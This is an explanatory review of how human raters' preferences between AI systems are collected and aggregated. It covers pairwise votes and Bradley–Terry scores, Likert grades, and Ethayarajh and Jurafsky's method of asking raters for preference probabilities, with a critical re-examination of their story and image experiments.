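# Asking human raters for preference probabilities, and testing whether their answers are coherent

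## What do raters' preference labels record, and what do they leave out?

In human evaluation, people called raters or annotators judge what AI systems produce, such as stories, translations, pictures and answers to questions. Developers use these judgments to decide which of two systems is better and to train systems, because many of the qualities people care about in writing have no automatic test. Raters usually pick from a few fixed options, such as a grade from 1 to 5 or "A is better", and these answers are called categorical labels. A less common method is to ask raters for the percentage chance that one system is better than the other. Developers can then check a rater's consistency by asking the same question the other way round, since the two answers should sum to about 100. The main reasons for asking for percentages are the shortcomings of categorical labels.

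### Grades, choices and scores

In the simplest protocol, a rater grades one output at a time, and researchers rank the systems by their average grades. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) describes this as the standard way to evaluate generated text, usually with five ordered grades, called a five-point Likert scale. Some evaluators prefer a slider from 0 to 100. Translation researchers often ask raters for more detail. In the method that *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) calls the current state of the art, professional translators mark every error in a translation with its type and severity, and the errors determine the score.

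In the other common protocol, the rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. *Active Evaluation* (Mohankumar and Khapra, 2022) cites earlier studies in which people found this much easier than grading, because grading requires applying the same standard to every item. Public rankings of chatbots now rely mostly on choices between pairs. On Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both bad". In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), participants play two browser games built by coding agents and vote using the same four options.

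A pile of votes is not yet a ranking. Arena's *FAQ* names the Bradley–Terry model as the step between them, and Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, review its uses in sport, psychology and machine learning. The model gives each system i a score s(i) and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(i) − s(j))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap pushes the probability towards 0 or 1. The difference between the scores is the logarithm of the odds. A computer searches for the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Arena then stretches and shifts the scores so that they look like chess ratings. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call this change purely cosmetic in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*. On the published scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, and a lead of 50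 points means winning about 57% of the time.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the Bradley–Terry formula on 1.8 million Arena votes. For example, results against other models put Llama 3 70B about 0.42 points above the smaller Llama 3 8B, so the formula predicts that the larger model should win 60.3% of their direct comparisons. It won 64.7% of the 7,797 that did not end in a tie. The error is modest but systematic. In votes between two versions of one model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores predict. Bakshi and colleagues favour the explanation that voters compare near-copies on the few details where they differ. A Bradley–Terry score therefore depends on an assumption about voters that is only roughly right.

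### What a choice leaves out

A figure like 64.7% is a share of votes, and each vote records only which option a rater chose, not how confident the rater was. Suppose 100 raters compare two systems and 65 choose A. All 100 may have leaned slightly towards A, with 35 wavering and choosing B, or 65 may have been certain of A and 35 certain of B. The data are identical in both cases, although the raters share a weak preference in the first and strongly disagree in the second.

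Much of the apparent noise in a set of about 89,000 Arena comparisons, covering 116 languages, was disagreement between groups. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed these comparisons in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* and found that rankings fitted to one language or language family separated the models far more sharply than the global ranking did. Grok-4, for example, ranked among the top five of 52 models globally but last among votes in Afro-Asiatic languages.

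Ties also lose information about how good the options are. *3D GameDev Arena* counts both a tie and a "both bad" vote as half a win for each side, so two excellent games and two broken ones have the same effect on the scores. Moondra and colleagues keep ties but discard "both bad" votes.

A choice also doesn't record how much better the winner was. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting a spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly every rater would pick the corrected text in both cases, so Bradley–Terry would treat the two improvements as equally large. In their main example, model A removes a serious medical error on one prompt, a gain worth 100 units, while model B has slightly better wording on two other prompts, worth 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three comparisons, even though A is much better overall. They prove that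 no training method that uses only choices can always find the best model, because the same choices are compatible with preferences that rank the models differently.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had made a similar point about whole systems. A system may win more than half of its comparisons and still be less preferred if it occasionally fails catastrophically. They add that there is no canonical way to derive a preference between systems from preferences between outputs. One rater may count wins, and another may compare each system's worst output.

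Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, derive a lower bound on the worst-case loss. They assume that each user values every option between 0 and 1, makes a single comparison, and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in value multiplied by a number β. For any rule that turns these choices into a decision, there is some population for which the best option is worth, on average, at least about β/2 times as much as the rule's result. At β = 5, a user picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 more than 99% of the time, and the factor is about 2.5. Typical populations may lose far less, but the bound holds even with an unlimited number of users, so collecting more votes does not remove it.

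A stated percentage would fill only some of these gaps. It records how sure the rater is, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that it does not record how much better the preferred option is.

### What a grade leaves out

Raters can instead grade each text, but the gap between a 5 and a 2 may not show how much better they find one text than the other. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky examined this using utility theory, the part of economics that represents preferences by numbers. A text's utility is how good the rater finds it. Averaging grades treats them as utilities, which requires the step from 1 to 2 to be as large as the step from 4 to 5. In a survey they cite, 31 of 38 papers with Likert scales made that assumption, and one of them gave a reason for it.

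Suppose the steps really are equal. The rater still has to turn a fine-grained impression into a whole number, and rounding can reverse the result. Take a rater who always rounds up, and two systems with two outputs each:

| | First output | Second output | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, utility | 1.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| X, grade | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Y, utility | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Y, grade | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

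This rater likes Y better on average, but X ranks higher by grade because rounding added 0.9 to each of X's outputs and nothing to Y's. The order flips whenever the worse system gains more from rounding than it trails by in utility. Rounding up adds less than a full grade, so the order can flip only when the systems are less than one grade apart. New systems are often that close to the old ones they improve on.

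The example is contrived. Over several hundred outputs, with utilities scattered evenly between the grades, rounding would add about half a grade to both systems, and the errors would mostly cancel. The argument proves that a reversal can happen but doesn't show how often it does. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend replacing the grades with a continuous scale.

A continuous scale does not solve the problem of combining raters' judgments. Suppose three people score two systems from 0 to 100. Two of them use a narrow band of the scale and put X ahead by 2 points, while the third uses the whole scale and puts Y ahead by 30. Y wins on average, which is right if the third rater cares fifteen times as much but wrong if she just moves the slider further, and the scores alone don't show which is true. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier, whose result Ethayarajh and Jurafsky build on, showed that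 averaging works if all raters agree on the best and worst possible outcomes and on the score for each. Evaluators of translation can come close to this by showing everyone a correct translation and a wrong one, but a short story has no single best version to show.

Evaluators usually correct for differences between raters by standardising the scores, which means subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by the standard deviation of that rater's scores. WMT, the yearly machine-translation competition, did this after it moved in 2017 from ranking outputs against each other to scoring them from 0 to 100. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) shows that the same score can then take different values depending on the rater's other scores. A 50 becomes 0 if the rater's four scores are 25, 50, 50 and 75, but it becomes 0.39 if they are 0, 25, 50 and 75, and −0.39 if they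 are 25, 50, 75 and 100. A lenient rater and a rater who happened to receive good translations can give the same scores, so standardising may remove a real difference in quality along with the difference in leniency.

Averaging also assumes that a rater's opinion of a system is the mean of her opinions of its outputs. That assumption fails for a rater who would refuse to deploy any chatbot that ever produces a slur. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proposed asking raters for percentages about whole systems instead, which lets each rater decide how much a rare but serious failure counts.

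### The case for labels, and a warning about forced choices

Labels still have practical advantages. Song and colleagues had the same professional translators judge the same news translations in several ways. Comparing two translations on a five-point scale, from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other, took about 60% less time per output than marking errors one translation at a time. Agreement between translators was also slightly higher, though low with both methods. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, it was 0.218 with error marking and 0.238 with comparison for Chinese to English, and 0.235 and 0.240 for English to German. Error marking is laborious, so the time saved is little evidence of whether giving a percentage takes longer than making a choice. In the nearest evidence, from Whitfill and Slocum, labellers stated how much money an improvement was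 worth to them and reported that this took roughly 6 to 10% longer than a plain choice.

Labels are easy to audit, too. Anyone can run *Arena-Rank*, the code behind LMArena's leaderboards, for free on the votes the company has published, and produce a ranking in a few lines. A voter also doesn't need to understand probability to click on the better answer.

Still, asking raters for a single answer can distort the choice of automated judges as well as the ranking of chatbots. Many developers now use a language model to judge other models' outputs, and they choose the judge whose ratings agree best with human ones. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when more than one rating is reasonable. A comment may be toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another. A rater who must answer yes or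 no has to drop one of the readings, and people and models drop each reading at different rates. With a "response set", the rater instead ticks every answer that could reasonably apply. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, judges picked by forced-choice agreement performed as much as 31% worse than judges picked with response sets. In an earlier version of the study, on one toxicity task with eight judges, Mistral Small was the best judge by response sets and the second worst by forced choice.

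Guerdan and colleagues had only people's forced choices, so they simulated the human response sets in this study by varying the assumed chance that a rater who gave one answer would also have accepted the other. Forced choice can therefore lead researchers to pick the wrong judge if people are torn as often as the simulations assume, but how often they are needs to be measured. One remedy that doesn't require percentages is to add a "maybe" or "tie" option and tell raters exactly when to use it.

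### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

A percentage lets a rater express doubt directly but also gives her new ways to be wrong. Suppose a rater compares ten pairs of systems, and a later test settles which system in each pair is better, with no ties. For every pair, she gives the first system a 70% chance of being better. When asked about the second system instead, she gives it a 30% chance.

The rater's answers are coherent, meaning that they are consistent with each other under the rules of probability, since 70% and 30% add up to 100%. Calibration concerns how well her probabilities match how often she turns out to be right. If the first system proves better in seven of the ten pairs, her 70% was well calibrated. If it proves better in only four, her 70% was not well calibrated, though her answers are still coherent.

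Accuracy is how close each stated probability is to the outcome. One common measure is the average squared difference between the two, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. With seven hits she scores 0.21, and with four she scores 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by answering 50% every time. A rater who gave 100% to the seven winners and 0% to the other three would be perfectly accurate, but only as well calibrated as she was with seven hits.

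If only her answers to the reversed question changed, from 30% to 45%, each pair would sum to 115%. She would be incoherent, but her answers to the original question would be as accurate and well calibrated as before. Coherence is useful in practice because an evaluator can check it from the answers alone. Checking calibration and accuracy requires some record of which system was actually better, and there may be no such record for the quality of a story. But a rater who answers 50% to both questions without reading anything is also perfectly coherent.

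## How are preference probabilities collected, and what does the number mean?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's protocol, system-level probabilistic assessment (SPA), collects percentages about whole systems. (In machine translation research, SPA also stands for soft pairwise accuracy, an unrelated measure that appears in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024).) SPA's procedure is simple, but the resulting number is harder to interpret than it looks.

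### From sampling to the t-test

An evaluator first decides whose preferences to measure and on what kind of task. She then recruits raters who represent that group and draws m prompts from the task. Each rater reads m outputs from each of the two systems, one per prompt. The systems could respond to different prompts, but raters would then find the comparison harder and be less sure of their answers. Each person takes part only once because the aim is to estimate the opinion of a whole population, whereas many annotation projects have a few skilled raters produce most of the annotations.

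Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tried this on short stories by five "writers", whom raters knew only as A to E. Four were versions of the language model GPT-3 in different sizes, and the fifth represented human authors. Each rater read five stories per writer, 25 in all, on a newly drawn set of prompts. Raters knew that some of the writers were AI systems but not which ones. The researchers trimmed any human story that was longer than the longest machine story for the same prompt, so that raters could not treat length as a sign of quality. The task took about 20 minutes and paid $5. The researchers chose five stories per writer as a compromise between leaving raters unsure and raising the cost.

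Raters then answered questions such as "what is the % chance that writer A is better than writer E?", with this guidance:

| Answer | When to give it |
|---|---|
| 100% | Totally certain that A is better |
| 50–100% | Somewhat certain that A is better |
| 50% | No idea which is better |
| 0–50% | Somewhat certain that A is no better |
| 0% | Totally certain that A is no better |

The researchers said they expected raters to have some idea in most cases after five samples, though not the total certainty they might expect after 5,000.

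The evaluator averages the answers and uses a t-test to check whether the mean differs from 0.5. To calculate t, she divides the distance between the mean and 0.5 by the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of the number of raters. A large t means that such a mean would be unlikely if the population had no overall preference. An evaluator who compares several pairs of systems needs a stricter threshold, because each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. She can also ask each question the other way round and drop raters whose two answers sum to more than 110%.

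### Two assumptions about raters

The average estimates the population's preference only if stated probabilities are unbiased, meaning that each rater's errors average to zero even if individual answers miss her true probability. Raters who always exaggerate or always hedge don't meet this condition. Hedging does the most damage when one camp does it more than the other. Suppose six raters think system X has an 80% chance of being better but cautiously say 60%, while four think it has a 20% chance and say so. The true mean is 56%, but the stated mean is 44%, so the average favors the wrong system.

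The assumption also requires that the rater has a true probability to report. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in *Decision Under Conflict* (1992) that people often construct their preferences while they answer, so the form of the question influences the result. His earlier report on the same project, also titled *Decision Under Conflict* (1990), described an experiment with two bets: an 8-in-9 chance of winning $4 and a 1-in-9 chance of winning $40. When asked to choose, 71% of people took the safer bet, but 67% put a higher price on the long shot. His explanation was that people give more weight to features in the same units as the answer, so a question about a dollar price draws attention to the dollar prize. Similarly, a question that asks for a percentage might lead raters to count how many stories each writer won, but this is a guess, since Tversky studied bets and forecasts, not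 judgments of text.

Raters' answers are at least not arbitrary. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that annotators' answers within a theme in the PluriHarms dataset varied less, on average, than a random baseline for the same person. Inconsistency differed by degree among annotators, and there was no separate group of bad raters whom an evaluator could remove.

The GPT-3 trial may have introduced its own bias. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warned raters that they would reject work if the answers were "unusually different from other survey respondents". This gives a rater with unusual taste a reason to move her answer towards what she expects other people to say. The warning may deter careless work, but it also makes disagreement harder to measure accurately.

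SPA also assumes that a rater's probability for X over Y and her probability for Y over X sum to 1, and that an indifferent rater gives 0.5 to both. This leaves no room for a tie as a separate outcome, although a rater may be certain that two writers, A and E, are equally good. A is then "no better" than E, so under the guidance she should answer 0%. She should also answer 0% if E is listed first, so her two answers would sum to 0% instead of 100%. If 20 out of 100 raters do this and the other 80 average 50%, the mean falls to 40%, and whichever writer is listed first looks worse. Replacing "no better" with "worse" in the guidance would remove most of the problem, though 50% would still mean both "equal" and "no idea".

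### Four meanings of a percentage

Tversky wrote that when people give an event a 30% chance, they consider it as probable as drawing a red ball from a box with 30 red balls and 70 green ones. We can check whether it rained at the weekend, but no obvious event settles whether writer A is better than writer E, so raters can mean different things by the percentage they give.

The guidance in the GPT-3 trial is worded in terms of certainty, which suggests that the number should express the rater's *belief* about which system is better overall. The remark about 5,000 samples suggests that her own verdict after much more reading could settle this. The wording is still ambiguous, because the theory behind SPA concerns each rater's own preference, while the question asks which writer "is better", and a reader can recognise good writing that she does not enjoy.

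A rater might instead report the share of outputs on which X wins. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) draws a similar distinction for algorithms tested on many data sets. The model produces a range of estimates of A's long-run win rate against B. If 90% of those estimates are above one half, an analyst can be 90% confident that A is better, even if A wins only slightly more than half the time.

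The number could also be the *share of people* who prefer X. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) use this meaning for language models that act as judges, defining the target as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer one response to the other. To estimate it, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash vote ten times on each pair of responses, playing a randomly chosen persona each time. The percentage comes from counting these votes, so no voter states a percentage for their own preference.

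Finally, a rater may use the scale for *strength of preference* and answer 90% because X is much better, or 55% because it is slightly better. In the following cases a fully informed and honest rater would give very different answers depending on which meaning she had in mind:

| Case | Belief that X is better | Share of outputs X wins | Share of people who prefer X | Strength of her preference |
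|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stories are identical except that Y's always have one more typo | 100% | 100% | 100% | Tiny |
| X wins on 60% of prompts, and everyone judges by counting wins | 100% | 60% | 100% | Slight |
| She loves everything X writes but knows that 70% of readers prefer Y | 100% | 100% | 30% | Strong |
| X wins nine times in ten, but its tenth story contains a slur, and she and half of all readers reject X for it | 0% | 90% | 50% | Strong, for Y |

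In the last two cases, the meaning she chooses changes which system she appears to favour.

In real judgments, strength of preference and certainty are usually more closely related than in the table. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale, and ten of them repeated their judgments three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response again in 73.9% of the cases they had first called "much better" and in 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar link between strength and agreement among people in HelpSteer3, a set of human preference judgments. The researchers set aside one annotator's judgment at a time and looked at cases where all the others favoured the same answer. The stronger the others' preferences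 were, the more often the annotator who had been set aside agreed with them. Strength is therefore a rough guide to a rater's certainty and to other people's views, but a rater can still be completely certain of a trivial difference, such as the typo in the table.

### One average, different groups

Even if every rater reports her belief, the same mean can come from raters who are all unsure or from raters who are certain but disagree. Ten raters who are each 60% sure that X is better have a mean of 0.6, and so do six raters who are certain of X and four who are certain of Y. If each rater votes for the system she considers more likely to be better, X wins 10 to 0 in the first group, despite every rater's doubt, and 6 to 4 in the second.

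The t-test result depends on this difference because the test accounts for the spread of the answers. In the divided group, the standard deviation is about 0.52 and t is only 0.6, which is far from significant. A 60–40 split between raters who are certain would need about 100 raters to pass the usual 5% threshold. If the doubtful raters divide evenly between answers of 55% and 65%, t is 6, and ten raters are more than enough. Readers can't tell from a mean and a significance level alone whether raters were doubtful or divided, so evaluators should also publish the individual answers.

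Someone who is 60% sure that X is better might vote for X every time, or only about 60% of the time. The nearest evidence comes from people's predictions of their own decisions. In a manuscript included in Tversky's 1990 report, he and Dale Griffin describe asking 24 academics with competing job offers how likely they were to accept each one. The academics gave their favourite an average chance of 66%, and 23 of the 24 then took it. In a larger study, 60 students predicted which statements they would choose in a later opinion poll. Their average confidence was 81%, but they were right 87% of the time. On this evidence, people follow their leanings more reliably than their percentages suggest. But choosing a job matters far more than choosing between two storytellers, and "slightly better" judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were much less stable.

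Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices between two options can't show whether raters are wavering or divided. Their model describes each comparison by three quantities: the average direction of preference, the lasting disagreement between people, and the share of responses that are really "no preference". The votes determine only the average direction. If 60% of votes go to X, the share with no preference could be anything from 0 to 80%, on the assumption that people with no preference choose at random. Three groups of 100 raters show how this happens:

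| Group | Votes for X | Change their vote when asked again | Choose "no preference" if they can | Honest statements of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers and picks X 60% of the time | 60% | 48% | 0% | All say 60% |
| 60 always pick X and 40 always pick Y | 60% | 0% | 0% | 60 say 100%, 40 say 0% |
| 20 always pick X and 80 have no preference | 60% | 40% | 80% | 20 say 100%, 80 say 50% |

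In every group, two different raters disagree 48% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues show that the lasting disagreement is twice the difference between this rate and the rate at which one rater disagrees with herself. Researchers can therefore measure the lasting disagreement by asking the same raters again, and can measure the remaining quantity with a "no preference" button. The proof assumes that a rater's second answer is independent of her first, which fails if she remembers her first answer.

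The last column of the table goes beyond their model, which does not include stated probabilities. All three groups average 60%, but the individual answers differ, so one question per rater would be enough to tell the groups apart. This is an advantage of percentages over votes, but it depends on raters reporting their own belief. If members of the divided group instead reported the share of people who prefer X, they would all say 60%, and an evaluator would mistake them for the group that wavers.

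### Why the number depends on how much raters read

According to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, a rater who has read no outputs should answer 50%. After reading a few she may answer 70%, and eventually she becomes certain and answers 0% or 100%. They still treat each "agent" as having a fixed probability, because they count the same person as a different agent once she has read more outputs. Her answer therefore depends on how many outputs she has read, and the group's mean depends on how many its raters have read.

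A simple model shows how much the number of samples matters. Suppose X writes the better story on 60% of prompts, and raters judge systems by counting wins. They know that one system wins 60% of the time but not which one. By Bayes' rule, each win for X multiplies the odds that X is the better system by 1.5, and each loss divides them by 1.5. A rater who sees X win four times out of five should therefore have odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, and answer 77%. Other raters will see fewer wins for X, and the mean answer across many raters is about 0.59 after five stories per system, 0.74 after twenty and 0.97 after a hundred, although X's true win rate stays at 60%. An evaluator therefore can't compare means from two studies unless both showed raters the same number of stories per system.

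Real raters probably don't update as the model above does. Tversky and Griffin found that people pay too much attention to how one-sided the evidence is and too little to how much of it there is. In that model, 13 wins out of 20 should leave a rater 92% sure, more than the 77% that four wins out of five justify. But 65% is a less impressive record than 80%, and many people would be less confident after the longer trial. This would make raters overconfident when they read a few lopsided samples and underconfident when they read many balanced ones. The overconfidence would counteract the kind of underconfidence the students showed about their own later choices, so the direction of the error in SPA is hard to predict from this work.

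Raters may not all end up certain. Health economists face a similar problem when they ask people to choose between hypothetical jobs, because a short description leaves out much of what a real applicant would find out. In *Handling resolvable uncertainty from incomplete scenarios in future doctors' job choice*, Pedersen, Mørkbak and Scarpa separate "resolvable" uncertainty, which should disappear as people gather information, from "unresolvable" uncertainty, and ask for choice probabilities to identify the resolvable part. Under SPA's account, all of a rater's doubt is resolvable. But a reader who loves X's jokes and Y's plots might remain torn after 5,000 stories, and one who finds the two equally good should stay at 50% however much she reads, as SPA's own assumption about indifference implies.

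### Letting raters do the aggregating

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky see no standard rule for turning preferences between outputs into preferences between systems, so they let each rater use their own. They also argue that the answers are easy to combine because every rater's probability lies between 0 and 1.

Probabilities from different raters are comparable only if 70% means the same thing to everyone. A scale with fixed limits doesn't ensure this, since people also use a slider from 0 to 100 differently. One objection to SPA is therefore that each rater may be answering a different question. Some of these differences are harmless. A rater who counts wins and a rater who can't forgive a slur disagree about what makes a system good, and a measure of the population's preference should include both views. But raters may also differ in what they use the number to report. Suppose two raters agree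 that X wins on 60% of prompts and is therefore better. One reports her belief that X is better and says 100%, while the other reports the share of wins and says 60%. Their mean of 80% measures neither quantity. An evaluator also can't see which rule or meaning a rater used, because each rater does the aggregation mentally.

The objection casts more doubt on the size of the mean than on its direction, since both of these raters put X above 50%. It might help to ask a more specific question, such as how likely the rater would be to still prefer X after reading 1,000 more stories by each writer. That question is at least about an event whose outcome could be checked.

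Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that raters may misunderstand probability or skip the reading. SPA also does not measure how large a preference is, so a developer may learn that people almost certainly prefer a new system but not whether the improvement justifies the cost of deploying it. A single rater could still show the size of her own preference by grading the outputs on a continuous scale, because the problem of comparing scales arises only between different people.

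Preference probabilities for separate qualities are also hard to combine. Suppose a rater gives X a 70% chance of being more coherent and a 60% chance of being more factual. Multiplying these gives a 42% chance that X is better on both counts, but only if the two qualities are independent, which is unlikely when one partly depends on the other. The product also doesn't show which system the rater prefers if each is better in one respect. Averaging the two numbers would assume that coherence and factual accuracy matter equally. The researchers recommend also asking about overall preference, so that the rater decides how much each quality counts.

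## Did asking for probabilities recover the expected rankings?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested SPA twice in 2022, on short stories and on images. The AI models in both experiments are obsolete, so the results matter only as evidence about the method. In the story experiment, raters gave both percentages and grades, and the researchers had predicted the outcome of five comparisons. By their count, the percentages matched all five predictions and the grades matched two. Much of that difference depends on how they set up and scored the comparison.

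### Five comparisons between storytellers

*How Human is Human Evaluation?* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022), the first version of their paper, describes the story experiment in detail. The researchers recruited 100 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They dropped those who were not native English speakers or who took part more than once, which left 90.

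The story prompts came from WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas and stories from Reddit. The researchers left out any prompt with a question mark, because GPT-3 sometimes answered a question with an opinion essay. Writers A, B, C and D were the GPT-3 models ada, babbage, curie and davinci, from smallest to largest, and writer E stood for the human authors. After answering five percentage questions, each rater gave the first story by each writer a grade from 1 to 5.

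Nobody knew for certain which writers were better, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky based their predictions on earlier work. Larger versions of GPT-3 produced more coherent and grammatical text, so raters should prefer each model to the next smaller one. The other two predictions came from *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), which found that people could tell human writing from GPT-2's but not from davinci's. Ada is not much larger than GPT-2, so raters should prefer the human authors to ada, but they should be indifferent between the human authors and davinci.

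| X (named first) | Y | Expected | Average chance that X is better | Average grade of X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | human | Y better | 0.420 (p < 0.10) | −0.822 (p < 0.01) |
| babbage | ada | X better | 0.688 (p < 0.01) | 0.644 (p < 0.01) |
| curie | babbage | X better | 0.630 (p < 0.01) | 0.322 (not significant) |
| davinci | curie | X better | 0.575 (p < 0.01) | 0.244 (not significant) |
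| human | davinci | No difference | 0.544 (not significant) | −0.389 (p < 0.10) |

Here p is the probability that the average would be at least this far from "no preference" if raters had no preference overall. To correct for testing five pairs, the researchers used the Holm–Bonferroni method, in which the smallest p-value must fall below a fifth of the significance threshold, the next below a quarter, and so on.

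The percentages gave a significant result in the expected direction for four pairs and, as predicted, no significant difference for the fifth. The grades gave a significant result in the expected direction only for the two comparisons with ada. They also put davinci significantly ahead of the human authors, a result the researchers called "likely incorrect".

### Is five against two a fair score?

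The average grades and percentages both rank the four models by size, and they differ in direction only on whether the human authors or davinci wrote better. The comparison between the two methods therefore depends mostly on which differences were significant, and that depends on the threshold. The researchers used 0.10, which is looser than the usual 0.05. At 0.05, the percentages would no longer show a significant preference for the human authors over ada. The grades would no longer show a significant difference between the human authors and davinci, which would count as the indifference the researchers expected and bring the score to four to three.

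Counting a non-significant result as a success is questionable. An average of 0.544 is compatible with indifference, but also with a modest preference that 90 raters were too few to detect. A careless study with ten raters would probably also have found no significant preference, and so would have counted as a success.

The percentages also drew on five times as much reading as the grades. A rater gave her percentages after reading five stories by each writer, but she graded only the first of the five. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky thought grading all 25 stories would be onerous and unnecessary, and they argued that the comparison was fair because each rater contributed one percentage and one difference in grades for every pair of writers. But a writer's first story may be unusually good or bad, and averaging five grades would have reduced the effect of that luck.

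The published significance levels imply a standard error of roughly 0.17 for the difference in grades between the human authors and davinci. If the other differences were about as noisy, a standard error 15% smaller would have made both missing steps, from babbage to curie and from curie to davinci, significant at 0.10. Five grades per writer would have cut the standard error by 55% if all the noise came from differences between stories, and by less if some of it came from differences between readers. So grading more stories could plausibly have closed most of the gap between the methods. By the same estimate, the test of the grades had less than an even chance of detecting a true difference of 0.244 between davinci and curie, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe it as highly powered, meaning very likely to detect a real difference.

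Some of the predictions are also safer than others. It would be surprising if babbage wrote better stories than curie. The prediction about davinci and the human authors is much weaker, because Clark and colleagues tested whether people could identify machine-written text. Their participants read five texts and rated each on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". They were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3. Guessing would give 50%. For stories alone, the figures were 62% and 48%. But a reader who can't tell which story a machine wrote may still enjoy one of them much more.

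The studies also used different davinci models. Clark and colleagues used the original, while the story experiment used text-davinci-002, a later version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. According to an OpenAI help page, its training data ran to June 2021, while that of the experiment's three smaller models ended in October 2019. It is therefore safer to expect text-davinci-002 to beat curie, since it had advantages other than size, but less certain that it would tie with the human authors.

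The grades may even have been right about davinci. In *The Next Chapter*, Xie, Cohn and Lau (2023) had raters grade stories by humans and by text-davinci-001, the version before the one in the SPA experiment, also on prompts from WritingPrompts. The model's average scores were significantly higher on all five qualities, including coherence (4.67 against 4.22), relevance to the prompt (4.28 against 3.05) and interest (3.47 against 2.97). The researchers had cut the human stories to their first ten sentences, and they warn that many may have lost their endings. The SPA experiment also shortened human stories, so its raters may have been comparing complete machine stories with incomplete human ones.

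If raters really preferred davinci's stories to the shortened human ones, the grades detected a preference that SPA missed, and the score at the 0.10 level is again four to three. But Xie and colleagues also used five-point grades, so their result can't rule out that grading itself favours machine-written stories.

Different rating formats can produce different rankings, with no sign of which is right. In *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026), two annotators judged four systems' answers to 27 legal questions. One system received the best grades for completeness, factual grounding and legal correctness, but the annotators preferred another when ranking all four. The study is tiny, and the annotators may have cared about something the three grades did not cover. To decide between formats, researchers need comparisons where they know the right answer independently of the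 ratings.

### Images from scrambled prompts

The image experiment came closer to having a known answer. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky compared images that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E made from ordinary prompts with images it made from scrambled versions of the same prompts. The two "systems" differed only in whether the prompt made sense, so the images from the original prompts should win. Such an easy comparison tests whether people give sensible percentages, but it provides little evidence about whether SPA can detect the small improvements that developers usually care about.

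The researchers collected answers with 1, 2, 4 and 8 images of each kind, which tests SPA's assumption that raters become more certain as they see more outputs. With one image of each kind, raters were more confident than a single example could justify. Tversky and Griffin's work on confidence would predict this, since a single comparison with a clear winner is completely one-sided evidence.

The practical lesson for anyone using SPA is to show raters several outputs from each system. Raters in the story experiment saw five, but the experiment didn't vary that number, so we can't tell from it whether five was enough. The paper reports the image results only as a chart, without a table of averages like the one for stories.

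In the image experiment, raters judged each comparison in both directions. Before the researchers excluded anyone, the probabilities raters gave for the two kinds of image did not add up to 100%. It is hard to tell which way the answers leaned, because the paper's description of the asymmetry contradicts its example. To deal with the problem, the researchers applied the 110% limit, which left 29 people. They could not have applied this filter to the stories, because those raters gave only one answer about each pair.

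### The writer named first

The five questions about stories asked for the chance that A was better than E, B than A, C than B, D than C, and E than D. All three comparisons between models therefore named the expected winner first. This order matters if raters' complementary judgments don't sum to 100%. If they sum to 115% on average, perhaps because asking whether one writer is better brings that writer's strengths to mind, raters with no overall preference would give an average of 57.5% to whichever writer was named first.

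That is exactly the average that davinci received against curie. The t-test would treat those extra 7.5 points as a real preference, and more raters would only make the mistake look more certain. The table shows what would happen to each result if every first-named writer had received such a bonus:

| Question | Reported average | Average without a 7.5-point bonus |
|---|---|---|
| ada better than human | 0.420 | 0.345 |
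| babbage better than ada | 0.688 | 0.613 |
| curie better than babbage | 0.630 | 0.555 |
| davinci better than curie | 0.575 | 0.500 |
| human better than davinci | 0.544 | 0.469 |

Davinci's lead over curie disappears, and two other leads shrink. The human authors' lead over ada grows, because that question named the expected loser first. The human authors also fall slightly behind davinci, as they did in the grades.

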